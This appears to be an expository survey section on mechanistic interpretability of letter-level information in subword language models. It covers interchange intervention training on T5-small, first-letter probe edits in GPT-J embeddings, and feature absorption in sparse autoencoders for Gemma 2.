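An interchange intervention can fail on an existing model simply because the researcher has not found where the model encodes the letters. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training*, avoided this search by choosing a place for each letter in advance and training the network until exchanges at those places had the right effects. They used T5-small, a language model with 60 million parameters, which has an encoder that turns the whole input into hidden states and a decoder that writes the output from them.

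The training raised accuracy on all 15 test sets, in one case from 2.91% to 72.63%. These gains are evidence that a subword model can store letters separately and use them, but much weaker evidence about what a model does without such training.

### Training a network to pass the exchange test

The method, interchange intervention training (IIT), comes from Geiger, Wu and colleagues, in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. An exchange test leaves the network as it is. In training, the causal model's output becomes the label, and gradient descent changes the network until its output matches. For a network N, a causal model C, a variable V and its site H, the loss is

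Σ loss(N(b; H ← H(s)), C(b; V ← V(s))),

summed over pairs of a base b and a source s. The error signal flows back through the copied values into the source run as well as through the base run. The layers below the site therefore receive two updates, and the network learns both to write the variable at the site and to read it from there.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂ and 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, and the output is "true" if these values add up to more than 1. The network gets all four possible inputs right. The causal model has one variable for each input, and each variable's site is one neuron.

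With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, copying the first input into the base gives (1, 1), so the causal model outputs "true". Copying the first neuron gives 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, so the network outputs "false". There are 16 ordered pairs for each of the two variables, and six of these 32 exchanges fail. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 81.25%, although accuracy on the task is perfect. After a single training update on one failing pair, which changes the weights slightly, all 32 exchanges succeed and the network still answers every ordinary input correctly.

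No ordinary input puts the hidden neurons at 0.45 and 0.5. IIT includes such mixed states in the training data, so the later layers learn to handle them. A swap that works after IIT might therefore fail in a network trained without IIT, even if that network stores the same information in the same place.

If the loss is zero over all pairs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network for that variable and site. In practice the loss rarely reaches zero, and researchers train on a sample of pairs. The method imposes a causal model that the researcher supplies, as *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out, so it can't discover one. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses IIT to predict blood sugar in people with type 1 diabetes, warns that assigning variables to different sites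 can give different results.

### Moving a letter to a different position

Huang and colleagues wanted the network to use a single code for each letter in every position, so they copied letters between positions as well as within them. They call this type-level IIT because it treats all the letter variables as one type, with the same set of possible values. If they had copied first letters only into first letters and third letters only into third letters, the network could have used unrelated codes for "d" in those two positions, and every exchange would still have succeeded.

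Their main example uses the task of writing a string backwards. The base is "abc", for which the correct output is "cba", and the source is "def". The intervention sets the last letter of "abc" to the first letter of "def". The causal model now holds a, b and d, and outputs "dba". With L1 and L3 for the letter variables and S1 and S3 for their sites, the training asks for

N(abc; S3 ← S1(def)) = C(abc; L3 ← L1(def)) = "dba".

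(One passage in the paper swaps the two indices, but the paper's figure and later description agree with this version.) The vector that the network produced for a "d" at the start of "def" now has to work as a "d" at the end of "abc". A site's contents can therefore identify only the letter, whose position is indicated by which site holds it.

Geiger and colleagues had already tried exchanges of this kind on images. Each image was a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determined which of the other three was the answer. The training images never had a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the two lower positions had similar gaps. They tested whether an image-recognition network could handle digits in positions where those digits had not appeared during training.

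| Training | Task accuracy on test images | Exchange accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.00 | 20.60 |
| IIT, same position only | 0.09 | 16.88 |
| IIT, between positions | 93.93 | 94.85 |
| Standard, with quadrants swapped between images | 90.90 | 92.00 |

Swapping hidden states within one position did not help. Swapping them between positions can move a "2" from the bottom left to the top right, a case missing from the training images. Swapping quadrants of the images themselves creates much the same cases without changing the hidden states, and it worked nearly as well. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from teaching the network that a digit means the same thing in every position.

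Huang and colleagues did not run the equivalent comparison for letters, which would train an ordinary T5-small on the altered strings as plain text, so it is unclear how much of their improvement depends on exchanging hidden states.

### Sixteen slots in one hidden state

A hidden state in T5-small consists of 512 numbers, and no token in the model's vocabulary is longer than 16 characters. Huang and colleagues divided the first 256 numbers into 16 slots of 16 numbers each, one slot per character, and left the other 256 for everything else the model represents. If "cart" is a single token, c belongs in numbers 1 to 16, a in 17 to 32, r in 33 to 48 and t in 49 to 64. When the tokenizer splits a string into several tokens, each token's state has its own set of slots.

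The slots are blocks of ordinary coordinates. Training changes the network to fit these slots, so the method doesn't need to learn a rotation, whereas distributed alignment search does.

For reversal, the slots are in the hidden states after the first encoder layer. Huang and colleagues think the choice of layer matters less for this task, because the decoder can do the reversing by itself. When the answer depends on recognising a word, they recommend an early layer, presumably so that later layers can work with the letters.

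The total loss has two parts:

L = λ₁ × loss(N(x), y) + λ₂ × loss(N(b; slots ← slots(s)), y*)

The first part is the usual training on a task input x with its correct output y. The second compares the model's output after an exchange of hidden states with the counterfactual label y*, which the causal model provides. Huang and colleagues give each part a weight of 1.

Each exchange needs a base, a source and a counterfactual label. They generate these triplets as follows:

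1. Pick a random training example as the base, such as "abc".
2. Choose some of its characters at random and assign each a random new value. Changing the third character to "d" gives "abd".
3. Find the correct output for the altered string. For "abd", this is "dba".
4. Search the training data for a source that contains all the new characters, such as "def". If there is none, go back to step 2.

They repeat this until they have five to ten times as many triplets as training examples. A single exchange can replace up to eight characters in the four tasks on single words or numbers, and more in the two tasks with longer inputs.

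In step 3, a simple program can compute the output for reversal and unit conversion. The other tasks depend on English vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues accept an altered string only if it already occurs as an input in the training data, and they reuse its label. In these tasks, the exchanges add no new pairs of string and answer. They train the network to also reach answers it is already learning by combining letters from two different inputs.

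Training took about 2.5 times as long as for the ordinary model. The method adds no weights, and the finished model runs as fast as the ordinary one.

### Six tasks and their results

Huang and colleagues trained separate models for six tasks, with 20,000 to 100,000 training examples each:

- **Reversal:** write a string backwards, so "txpraa" becomes "aarpxt". The strings need not be words.
- **Unit conversion:** move the decimal point in a number, as in converting 1.23 m to 123 cm.
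- **Unscrambling:** recover a word from its shuffled letters, such as "kitten" from "tkneti".
- **Spelling correction:** correct a single word, such as "misspellde". Most of the errors are artificial, but one test set contains real ones.
- **Spelling correction in context:** choose the correction that fits the sentence. "Actuall" becomes "actual" in "the actuall name" and "actually" in "was actuall happy".
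- **Word search:** find a reversed word that matches a definition in a string of 24 letters. For "color", the answer in "augustmacaronihsilgneerg" is "green", and for "a written or spoken language" it is "english".

An output counts as correct only if the whole string is right, although for unscrambling and single-word correction some other valid English words also count. "Unseen" in the table means the input's tokens did not occur in the task's training data. The last column shows scores for ByT5-small, a 300-million-parameter relative of T5 that reads and writes single bytes, which are single characters in English text.

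| Task and test set | T5-small | T5-small with letter slots | Gain | ByT5-small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal, seen tokens | 49.29 | 59.72 | 10.43 | 99.22 |
| Reversal, unseen tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | 27.76 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion, seen | 86.84 | 95.02 | 8.18 | 99.68 |
| Unit conversion, unseen | 65.00 | 67.65 | 2.65 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling, seen | 97.80 | 98.97 | 1.17 | 99.19 |
| Unscrambling, unseen | 2.91 | 72.63 | 69.72 | 74.71 |
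| Spelling correction, seen | 69.29 | 77.02 | 7.73 | 76.14 |
| Spelling correction, unseen | 63.21 | 63.91 | 0.70 | 80.08 |
| Spelling correction, real errors | 44.85 | 51.79 | 6.94 | 31.32 |
| Correction in context, one valid answer | 58.11 | 67.00 | 8.89 | 72.88 |
| Correction in context, context decides | 36.59 | 46.55 | 9.96 | 33.66 |
| Word search, unseen | 24.07 | 61.27 | 37.20 | 68.62 |
| Word search, overlapping words | 93.65 | 94.27 | 0.62 | 72.67 |
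| Word search, reworded definitions | 71.17 | 72.19 | 1.02 | 84.06 |
| Word search, overlapping and reworded | 64.13 | 64.82 | 0.69 | 57.52 |

The gains on unseen tokens range from 0.70 to 69.72 points, so an average describes them poorly. The average calculated from the table is about 27.6, slightly less than the 28.21 that Huang and colleagues give in their text.

The gains on seen tokens are smaller, but they are easier to interpret because both versions of T5-small receive the same input. The slots clearly help with reversal and most of the spelling tests. On the test where context determines the correction, the model with slots also beats every character-level model in the comparison. Its lead over the best of them, a T5-small that reads letters and writes subword tokens, is only 1.29 points. GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model that Huang and colleagues tested in December 2022 with worked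 examples in the prompt, scored 78.40% on the same test without any letter training.

The model with slots doesn't always rely on the letters. In the hardest word search test, 72.96% of its answers occurred in the puzzle's reversed letters, compared with 67.80% for plain T5-small and 99.68% for ByT5-small. But its answers fitted the definition more often than ByT5-small's did (67.97% compared with 57.67%).

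### Reading letters and writing them

Huang and colleagues also trained versions of T5-small that read subword tokens as before but write their answers one letter at a time. The results suggest that the low scores on reversal have a cause other than the slots holding the letters badly.

| Reversal | Writes subword tokens | Writes letters |
|---|---|---|
| Seen tokens, no slots | 49.29 | 99.15 |
| Seen tokens, slots | 59.72 | 99.73 |
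| Unseen tokens, no slots | 0.25 | 5.73 |
| Unseen tokens, slots | 28.01 | 87.72 |

With slots in both cases, accuracy on unseen tokens rises from 28.01% to 87.72% when the model may write letters instead of subword tokens, so much of the difficulty must lie in the output. To write "aarpxt" in subword tokens, the decoder has to find tokens that spell this unusual string. It therefore also needs to know how the tokens it writes are spelled, but the exchanges train only the encoder's side of the problem.

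Rabe and colleagues, who built spelling into a model's embeddings, saw a different failure. On the reversal task, their models consistently wrote the word forwards, such as "wheat" instead of "taehw". They conclude that reversal requires more than access to the letters. T5-small had 20,000 reversal examples from which to learn the procedure, so its remaining errors more likely come from writing the result.

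In the first row of the table, a T5-small without slots reversed 99.15% of strings made of seen tokens once it could write letters. It could hardly have done so without the letters of those tokens, so ordinary training on the task must make them available somewhere in the network. Its accuracy fell to 5.73% on unseen tokens, which suggests that it learned much of this spelling token by token during training on the task, and that whatever spelling information it had beforehand helped little.

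### How the researchers supply unseen spellings

Type-level IIT alone does not teach the network how to fill the slots for a token it never saw in training, so Huang and colleagues fill them with average vectors, one per character. To compute these, they run the trained model on 2,000 random training examples, collect the slot vectors, and average all the vectors for each character across words and positions.

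Their example is the unseen token "stressed". They first replace it in the input with tokens from the training data with the same total number of letters, here the tokens of "smargana" ("anagrams" backwards). They then overwrite the eight slots with the standard vectors for s, t, r, e, s, s, e and d, and let the model continue. The correct output is "desserts".

This procedure requires a program that already has the spelling of "stressed", while the plain T5-small in the comparison receives only the unfamiliar token. The increase from 0.25% to 28.01% on reversal, or from 2.91% to 72.63% on unscrambling, therefore shows that the rest of the network can use letters supplied to it, not that the model worked out the letters of unseen tokens.

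Character-level models are a fairer comparison because they also receive the spelling. The model with slots scores slightly below ByT5-small on unscrambling (72.63% against 74.71%) but far below it on reversal (28.01% against 99.09%). In single-word spelling correction, supplying the letters of unseen tokens raised accuracy by only 0.70 points over the model without them.

The procedure tests whether the slots work as intended. An average over many words can stand for "s" only if the network uses nearly the same code for "s" everywhere, which the exchanges between positions were meant to achieve. The 256 free numbers also come from the replacement tokens, so in the example they may carry information about "smargana". If the network relied on them for spelling, it would tend to produce "anagrams". The version that writes letters reproduced the inserted letters in the right order for 87.72%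 of the strings, which is good evidence that the slots control the output in reversal.

### The missing exchange accuracy

Huang and colleagues train on exchanges but don't report interchange intervention accuracy for any pairs, held-out or not. Their evidence is task accuracy and plots of the slot vectors. The test with inserted letters comes closest to an exchange, but it replaces all of a token's slots at once and uses averages, whereas an exchange would use the values from one source.

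Task accuracy cannot show whether the slots work for unfamiliar combinations. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to determine the logical relation between two sentences. Adding artificial sentences to the training data gave excellent task accuracy but very low exchange accuracy, so the network was not solving the task the way the causal model does. IIT brought both measures close to 100%. Similarly, a T5-small might correct spelling better after IIT just because its training was more varied, even if its slots work only for familiar combinations.

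Held-out tests also help show whether the training worked. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) used a stricter form of IIT to train small networks to carry out 30 simple programs, and checked whether each network reproduced its program's behaviour on new inputs. Of the 30 candidates, 21 failed this check, and another did not compile in time. The tasks and networks were different from those here, but the result is a reason not to assume that the training teaches a network the intended program.

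A direct test for reversal would be easy to run. With "cart" as the base and "mist" as the source, copying the source's third slot into the base's third should change the output from "trac" to "tsac". Copying the source's first slot into the base's third should give "tmac". The test should use tokens that did not appear in the training exchanges. They should still have appeared in the ordinary task training, because otherwise the network would not have learned how to fill their slots.

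### The free half of the hidden state

Standard IIT exchanges only the parts of the network to which the causal model assigns a variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) show in *InterpBench* that some of the computation can end up in other parts. They trained small transformers to carry out known programs, with each step of a program assigned to particular components. All of the networks reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on validation data, but exchanging components that were supposed to play no part often changed the output.

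Their remedy, strict IIT, adds a third part to the loss. It exchanges a component with no assigned variable and penalises the network if the output differs from the correct answer for the base. In networks trained this way, exchanging the unassigned components had little effect. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, built on this work and separately checked accuracy on the task, after exchanging assigned components, and after exchanging unassigned ones. They also suspected that two of these components could compensate for each other if the training exchanged only one at a time, so they exchanged random groups of unassigned components.

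The 256 free numbers in Huang and colleagues' model are not assigned to any letter. They could hold the token's identity, and later layers might work out the spelling from that, so the model might store each letter twice. For reversal, this risk is smaller than in Gupta and colleagues' networks. An exchange can replace up to eight letters while the free half still comes from the base. The label then follows the new letters, so a network that took its spelling from the free half would often be wrong. The test with inserted letters also suggests that the risk is smaller.

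A strict test would swap only the free half and require the output to stay the same. That requirement makes sense for reversal, where only the letters should matter, but not for correcting "actuall" in a sentence, where the free half may legitimately hold information about the surrounding words. For such tasks, the causal model would first have to specify what else the hidden state should hold. Gupta and colleagues applied their method to whole attention heads and layers, and they list applying it to parts of a hidden state, such as these slots, as future work.

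### Letter clusters and the untrained baseline

Huang and colleagues also compared the slot vectors with those of a T5-small that had learned reversal without IIT. They took the 16-number vectors from 2,000 examples and reduced them to two dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. The points for each letter form a cluster in the model with slots, whichever token and position they come from, but points from the same coordinates in the baseline form no such clusters.

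The clusters confirm that the training worked as designed, since the exchanges reward the network for using similar vectors for the same letter. Vowels also lie near one another and away from consonants, with "y" mostly in between, although the reversal task treats vowels and consonants the same way. This pattern may come from T5-small's earlier training on ordinary text.

The absence of clusters in the baseline is weak evidence that it doesn't encode letters, because it wasn't trained to put a token's first letter in the first 16 numbers. Its letters could be spread across all 512 numbers, lie in directions that the two-dimensional plot discards, or become available only in a later layer. Hiraoka and Inui found something similar in larger models, where probes recovered later letters much better from higher layers. The baseline also reversed 49.29% of strings made of seen tokens, which would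 be very hard without information about their letters.

A fair comparison of the two models would require searching the baseline for its own way of storing letters, for instance with probes on the full hidden state or distributed alignment search at several layers. Measuring the baseline's exchange accuracy would also help. Geiger and colleagues did this in their digit experiment, where the network trained without IIT reached 88.80% on the training images. They attribute this result to its convolutional design, which keeps information from each part of an image together. An ordinary network can therefore come close to the intended structure without IIT, at least on familiar data.

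T5-small has no built-in separation between the letters of a token, because each token enters as a single vector. The researchers chose the slots, and the training might have worked as well with the letters in reverse order or in the other half of the state. Its success shows that T5-small can learn to keep letters in separate slots, but testing whether ordinary training leads to anything similar requires a model that wasn't trained to pass the test.

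## Editing the first letter of a token in GPT-J and Gemma 2

GPT-J and Gemma 2, an open model family that Google released in 2024, were trained to predict ordinary text, not to keep letters in separate slots. Researchers have changed first-letter information inside both and observed the effect on the answer. They removed or added parts of a vector using directions that a probe had learned, rather than copying values from a run on a second input. This is easier to do than a swap but harder to interpret.

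### Edits along a probe direction

A linear probe multiplies each entry of a vector x by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant, which gives w · x + b. If the total is positive, the probe classifies the letter as present. The weights w form a vector of the same length as x, so they define a direction in which x can be moved. Moving x along w raises the total, and moving it the opposite way lowers it. If the language model relies on the same direction, such a move should also change its answer.

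For a single direction q of length 1, a base state u and a source state v, an exchange produces

u + ((v − u) · q) q,

while an edit produces

u + c q.

The exchange sets the component along q to its value for the source, which is a value that occurs for a real token. In an edit, the researcher chooses c. This requires no source, so it avoids the shortage of one-letter pairs, but c can be much larger than any difference between real tokens.

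Distributed alignment search trains its rotation to produce the desired change in the output, so the search itself may create the effect. A probe learns only from labels such as "begins with s", so if its direction changes the model's answer, that is more independent evidence, provided the researcher hasn't tuned c too closely to the outcome.

### First-letter probes for GPT-J

Watkins and Bloom applied this method to the embeddings of GPT-J, which are vectors of 4,096 numbers, in a post on the online forum LessWrong. They first trained linear probes to detect the presence of each letter and got F1 scores close to those Kaushal and Mahowald got with multilayer perceptrons.

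Watkins and Bloom needed a question that GPT-J could answer with a single token, so that they could easily measure the effect of an edit. Asking whether a token contains a given letter did not work because GPT-J tended to answer "Y" every time, although it could often spell the same words letter by letter. Watkins and Bloom switched to first letters and trained 26 new probes, one for each letter.

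Their prompt starts with two examples: the string " heaven" begins with the letter "H", and " same" begins with "S". It then presents the token being tested, such as " peace", and stops just before the letter. GPT-J gave the correct letter for about 96.7% of more than 20,000 tokens.

The probes can also be used to identify a token's first letter without running the model. Watkins and Bloom computed the cosine similarity between each token's embedding and each of the 26 probe directions. This measure is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The letter with the highest similarity was correct for about 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of English letters, with or without a leading space.

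These similar accuracies don't show that GPT-J uses the same rule. If it did, both methods should fail on largely the same tokens, but the overlap between their failures was fairly small.

The 98.7% may also be too high for new tokens, because Watkins and Bloom scored the probes on the whole set, including tokens used in training. They acknowledge that overfitting may have affected their letter-presence probes, which did better than Kaushal and Mahowald's perceptrons on the four rarest letters (j, q, x and z), even though a perceptron can learn everything a linear probe can. They consider overfitting unimportant for their purpose because they wanted to know whether GPT-J uses the directions, which the edits test separately. But it may help explain why Hiraoka and Inui, who tested on held-out tokens, could not extract letters from the embeddings of newer models with linear probes.

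### Removing the first letter

If e is a token's embedding and w is the probe direction for its first letter, the edited embedding is

e′ = e − k × ((e · w) / (w · w)) × w.

The subtracted vector is k times the component of e along w, so e′ · w is (1 − k) times e · w. Setting k = 1 removes the component along the probe direction, k = 2 reverses it without changing its size, and larger values make the reversed component larger. Watkins and Bloom inserted e′ into the prompt in place of the token's normal embedding.

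| k | GPT-J names the correct first letter | The most similar probe is the correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.7% | 98.7% |
| 1 | 94.5% | 74.4% |
| 2 | 74.8% | 2.5% |

The GPT-J figures come from different random samples, with more than 20,000 tokens for k = 0 and just over 1,000 for the other two values of k. At k = 2, GPT-J was wrong for 265 of 1,052 tokens, or 25.2%.

Removing the whole component (k = 1) made very little difference to GPT-J's accuracy. If GPT-J applied each probe's yes-or-no rule, its accuracy should have dropped to zero, because all 26 probes have a negative constant b and therefore output "no" when w · x is zero. GPT-J can't simply be selecting the most similar direction either, because that rule fails almost completely at k = 2.

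Choosing the most similar direction still works for most tokens at k = 1. Embeddings usually point slightly away from the directions of all the other letters, so a similarity of zero is still the highest of the 26. This rule fails at k = 1.14 on average, while GPT-J fails only at values about four times as large.

Watkins and Bloom continued up to k = 29 and found that the k needed to change GPT-J's answer varied widely between tokens. The answer for " hatred" changed from "H" to "A" at k = 2, and the answer for " administration" changed from "A" to "D" at k = 11. For " car", it changed from "C" to "R" only at k = 17. For " contact", GPT-J still answered "C" at k = 29.

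At k = 2, 91% of the wrong answers were another letter of the same token. A random guess would match one of the five remaining letters of a six-letter token less than a fifth of the time. In the series up to k = 29, the first wrong answer was the token's second letter in 41.7% of cases, its third in 24.3%, its fourth in 10.7%, and a letter not in the token in 13.7%.

The pattern of errors suggests that several of the token's letters are available as possible answers, and that the first letter normally has the strongest support. If the edit had only damaged the embedding, the errors should have been spread much more evenly over the alphabet. A token's later letters also often rank high among the 26 probe similarities. The direction for "begins with e" thus seems to carry some information about an e elsewhere in the token, whereas a true first-letter variable would depend only on the first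 position.

### Adding a different first letter

Watkins and Bloom also tried to give tokens a new first letter by adding a multiple of that letter's probe weights:

e′ = e + c × w(new letter).

Watkins and Bloom took 100 random tokens and three random letters for each. With c = 0.005, which they chose after trying various values, GPT-J answered with the added letter in about 94% of the 300 trials. In all 18 failures, it gave the original letter, and 16 of these involved q, x, y or z. The weight vectors for these four letters are the shortest, so multiplying them by the same c adds less. When they rescaled all 26 vectors to the same length, success rose to 98%.

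This is stronger evidence than the removals because the edit is meant to produce a particular letter. If the edit only made GPT-J answer at random, the chosen letter would appear in about one trial in 26.

However, the edit leaves the old letter's component in place. Adding s to the embedding for " peace" makes it point towards both "P" and "S", and the "S" component is strong enough to determine the answer. Exchanging values along the same directions would instead replace the old ones.

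### Effects on the token's meaning

A selective edit should change the first letter without changing what the word means. Watkins and Bloom tested this by inserting edited embeddings into the prompt "A typical definition of '<token>' is" and letting GPT-J continue.

The removal tests used 189 whole English words for which GPT-J's first wrong answer had been the second letter. For almost all of them, the definition failed only when k was well above the value that changed the first letter. GPT-J defined " hatred" as a strong feeling of dislike or hostility up to k = 10, although it stopped naming "H" at k = 2. At k = 20, the definition became circular, and at k = 40 it was "a person who is not a member of a particular group".

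The margin was smaller for other words. "Growing" lost its first letter at k = 8, and its definition stayed fully intact only up to k = 10. Watkins and Bloom judged the definitions by reading them and gave no overall score. They also chose words for which the edit changed the letter in an orderly way, so the result may not hold as well for other tokens.

At k = 100, almost all meaning had disappeared. Most definitions followed a few stock patterns, such as membership of a group, a small round object or making a hole in something. The same definitions appeared when Watkins and Bloom pushed embeddings far enough along random directions, so the cause isn't specific to letters. They attribute these definitions mainly to distance from the centroid, the average of all GPT-J's token embeddings. Most embeddings lie between 0.9 and 1.1 from this point, and none lies further than 1.31.

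The additions show how this limits the method. The second column of the table gives the distance from the centroid of an embedding that starts at distance 1, after it moves at right angles to its original offset.

| Length of the added vector | New distance from the centroid | GPT-J names the added letter | Definitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.04 | Almost never | Mostly accurate |
| 0.61 | 1.17 | 98% | Some begin to drift |
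| 1.21 | 1.57 | Almost always | Mostly lost |

For the longest vectors, Watkins and Bloom measured distances of about 1.5 to 1.7, which fits this calculation. An edit therefore changes the letter but preserves the meaning only within a narrow range. At the middle setting, GPT-J still defined " body" correctly with an added m. But with an added v, it defined "artisan" as someone who lives in a rural area and works in the fields.

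The stock definitions also appear for some unedited tokens that rarely occurred in the training text, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp". Most of these tokens have embeddings unusually close to the centroid. Watkins and Bloom suggest that GPT-J produces such definitions whenever it receives an embedding it can't interpret. A large enough edit in any direction destroys the meaning, so its loss after a large edit is weak evidence that meaning and spelling share a direction.

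A useful control for spelling, too, would be to push embeddings the same distance along random directions and count how often GPT-J gives a different first letter. Watkins and Bloom don't report this. The control matters less for the additions, which succeed only if GPT-J outputs one particular letter, but it would help with the removals at high values of k.

### Spare copies and steering

Unlike probes alone, the edits show that GPT-J's answer depends on these directions. They also show that GPT-J has other sources of information about the first letter, because removing the component along the probe direction leaves it answering correctly almost as often as before. Even at k = 2, where the probe direction counts against the correct letter as strongly as it normally counts in its favour, three quarters of the answers are still right.

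The remaining information could lie in further directions for the same letter, or in directions for common beginnings such as "con", which would help explain why " contact" is so resistant to the edit. Later layers could also look up the first letter from the token's identity, which the edit leaves largely intact. Watkins and Bloom conclude that the probe directions are not the only mechanism. Sato and Sasano found that models learn about letters from several separate cues, including merge rules and grammar, and there is no obvious reason why the information from all of these should end up in one direction.

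To look for more copies, a researcher could train a second set of probes on the embeddings after removing the first set of directions. If the new probes also succeed, the researcher can remove their directions too and repeat until either the probes or GPT-J fail.

Adding a direction may steer the answer towards "S" without changing any stored spelling. If later layers turn any component for "S" into a higher score for that letter, GPT-J will answer "S" whether or not the component represents the first letter of a word.

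The experiments cannot separate these possibilities because they test only the first letter. After an edit meant to change the first letter of " peace" to s, a researcher could also prompt GPT-J for the last letter, which should still be "e". If GPT-J again outputs "S", the edit promotes that letter regardless of the question. A prompt for the full spelling should give s, e, a, c, e. A yes-or-no question, such as whether the word begins with the same letter as "sun", would show whether GPT-J can use the new letter without outputting it.

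The researcher could address the size of the edit by replacing the components of " peace" along all 26 directions with those of " same". This would remove the evidence for "P" and add evidence for "S" in amounts that occur in real tokens. The swap might well fail, since embeddings point only slightly towards their own letter's direction and adding a vector of length 0.30 almost never changed the answer. If it did fail, GPT-J might still store the first letter in a form that these 26 directions only partly capture.

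### First-letter latents in Gemma 2

Watkins and Bloom proposed sparse autoencoders as a possible alternative to probes. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, a group that included Bloom, used first letters to test how well these autoencoders work. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break a model's hidden states into recognisable parts without being told what to look for. For a hidden state a, it computes

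f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)
â = W_dec f + b_dec.

The first line turns the hidden state into a long list of values f, called latents. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The second line approximates the hidden state from the latents. Each latent adds its own direction in W_dec to the reconstruction, in proportion to its value. Training penalises reconstruction error and the total activity of the latents, so only a few are active for any token. Ideally, each latent then represents one property, such as "begins with s".

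Chanin and colleagues mainly used Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and a published collection of autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. Their prompt gives examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T" before asking about a new token, and the autoencoder takes the hidden state at that token's position as input. They also trained a linear probe for each letter on 80% of the tokens and tested it on the rest.

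For each letter, one or a few latents had directions much closer to the probe's than all the others. However, no autoencoder identified first letters as well as the probes did. One of the better latents, number 6510 in an autoencoder for layer 3, had an F1 score of 0.81 for tokens that begin with s. It was active on most of them but inactive on " short", which Gemma can spell and the probe classifies correctly. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", was active instead.

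To find out which latents affect the answer, Chanin and colleagues used an ablation test, which removes one latent at a time:

1. Run the model on the prompt and compute the latents for the hidden state at " short".
2. Rebuild the hidden state from the latents and add back the reconstruction error, so that inserting the autoencoder does not itself change the output.
3. Set one latent to zero and let the remaining layers run.
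4. Measure the change in the logit of the correct letter minus the average logit of the other 25 letters.

Removing latent 1085 reduced this score far more than removing any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues took the component along the "begins with s" probe direction out of latent 1085, removing the rest of the latent no longer had a significant effect. Latent 1085 therefore affects the answer through its component along the probe direction.

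On " short", latent 1085 adds about as much of the "begins with s" direction as latent 6510 adds on other tokens. Its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it is about five times as active.

Differences between the experiments may explain the apparent conflict with the GPT-J results, where removing the probe component rarely changed the answer. Chanin and colleagues report a change in logits, which can be large even when "S" still has the highest score. They also edited a hidden state at layer 3 rather than the embedding. Because their prompt asks the question before the token appears, the hidden state at " short" may already hold part of the answer, which an embedding cannot.

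The ablation test also shows how late in the model swapping hidden states at the token's own position could still work. Removing latents at that position has little effect after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention has already moved the first-letter information to the end of the prompt.

### Why a letter latent can be inactive

Chanin and colleagues call the behaviour of latent 6510 "feature absorption" and trace it to the penalty on active latents. Because the word "short" always begins with s, an autoencoder can activate fewer latents if the latent for "short" represents both the word and its first letter.

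Their proof uses two directions of length 1 at right angles, f₁ for "begins with s" and f₂ for "short". The hidden state is f₁ for other words with s and f₁ + f₂ for "short". The autoencoder has one latent for each direction, and a number δ between 0 and 1 determines how far the second latent absorbs the first:

| Hidden state | First latent | Second latent | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ (another word with s) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
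| f₁ + f₂ ("short") | 1 − δ | 1 | 2 − δ |

The first latent adds f₁ to the reconstruction, and the second adds f₂ + δf₁. For "short", the result is

(1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂,

which is exact for every value of δ. The penalty for total activity is lowest at δ = 1, where the "begins with s" latent is completely inactive on "short". Training therefore favours absorption even though it does nothing for the reconstruction.

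Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data containing four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. In versions where the general feature varied in strength or the two features did not always occur together, the general feature's latent was often weakly active rather than inactive.

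The proof assumes that the model represents "begins with s" and "short" in separate directions. If so, the gap is a fault of the autoencoder, and the fact that latent 6510 is inactive does not mean that Gemma fails to encode the first letter of "short".

To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for tokens that the probe classified correctly while all the main latents for that letter were inactive. They counted a case as absorption only if a single other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer and pointed at least slightly along the probe direction. By this strict definition, absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. It was more common in autoencoders with more latents or fewer active ones. Researchers still use the first-letter tests on newer designs, such as the one in *Tree SAE* (2026).

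Information about a letter can also be split in a more orderly way, by case. In one autoencoder for Gemma's first layer, one latent responded to tokens that begin with a lowercase l and another to those that begin with a capital L. Swapping only one of these latents would miss part of the information about the letter.

Absorption is a bigger problem for an exchange. Suppose the base is " short", the source is " tall" and the site is latent 6510. The latent is inactive on both tokens, so exchanging it changes nothing and Gemma still answers "S". Exchanging latent 1085 as well would remove the s, but it would also remove much of what identifies the word "short". A learned direction in the full hidden state avoids this particular problem because it doesn't depend on how the autoencoder divides the information.

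### Edits beyond the first letter

As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to have edited or swapped a single letter after the first in a token of an unmodified language model. Watkins and Bloom edited only the first letter, though they report that linear probes can also detect second and third letters in GPT-J's embeddings, with varying success.

Results for first letters may not apply to later letters. In the models that Hiraoka and Inui examined, the embeddings contained much less recoverable information about later letters than about the first. The first letter also had the largest set of neurons that contributed to no other position. These neurons were most common in the middle layers, while the neurons for later letters were concentrated nearer the output. An edit to the embedding could therefore work for the "c" in "cart" but fail for the "r", even if the model spells the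 word perfectly.

*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) intervenes on models of letter sequences to edit items at chosen positions, but its corresponding tests on the encodings of language models replace whole words in a list or sentence.

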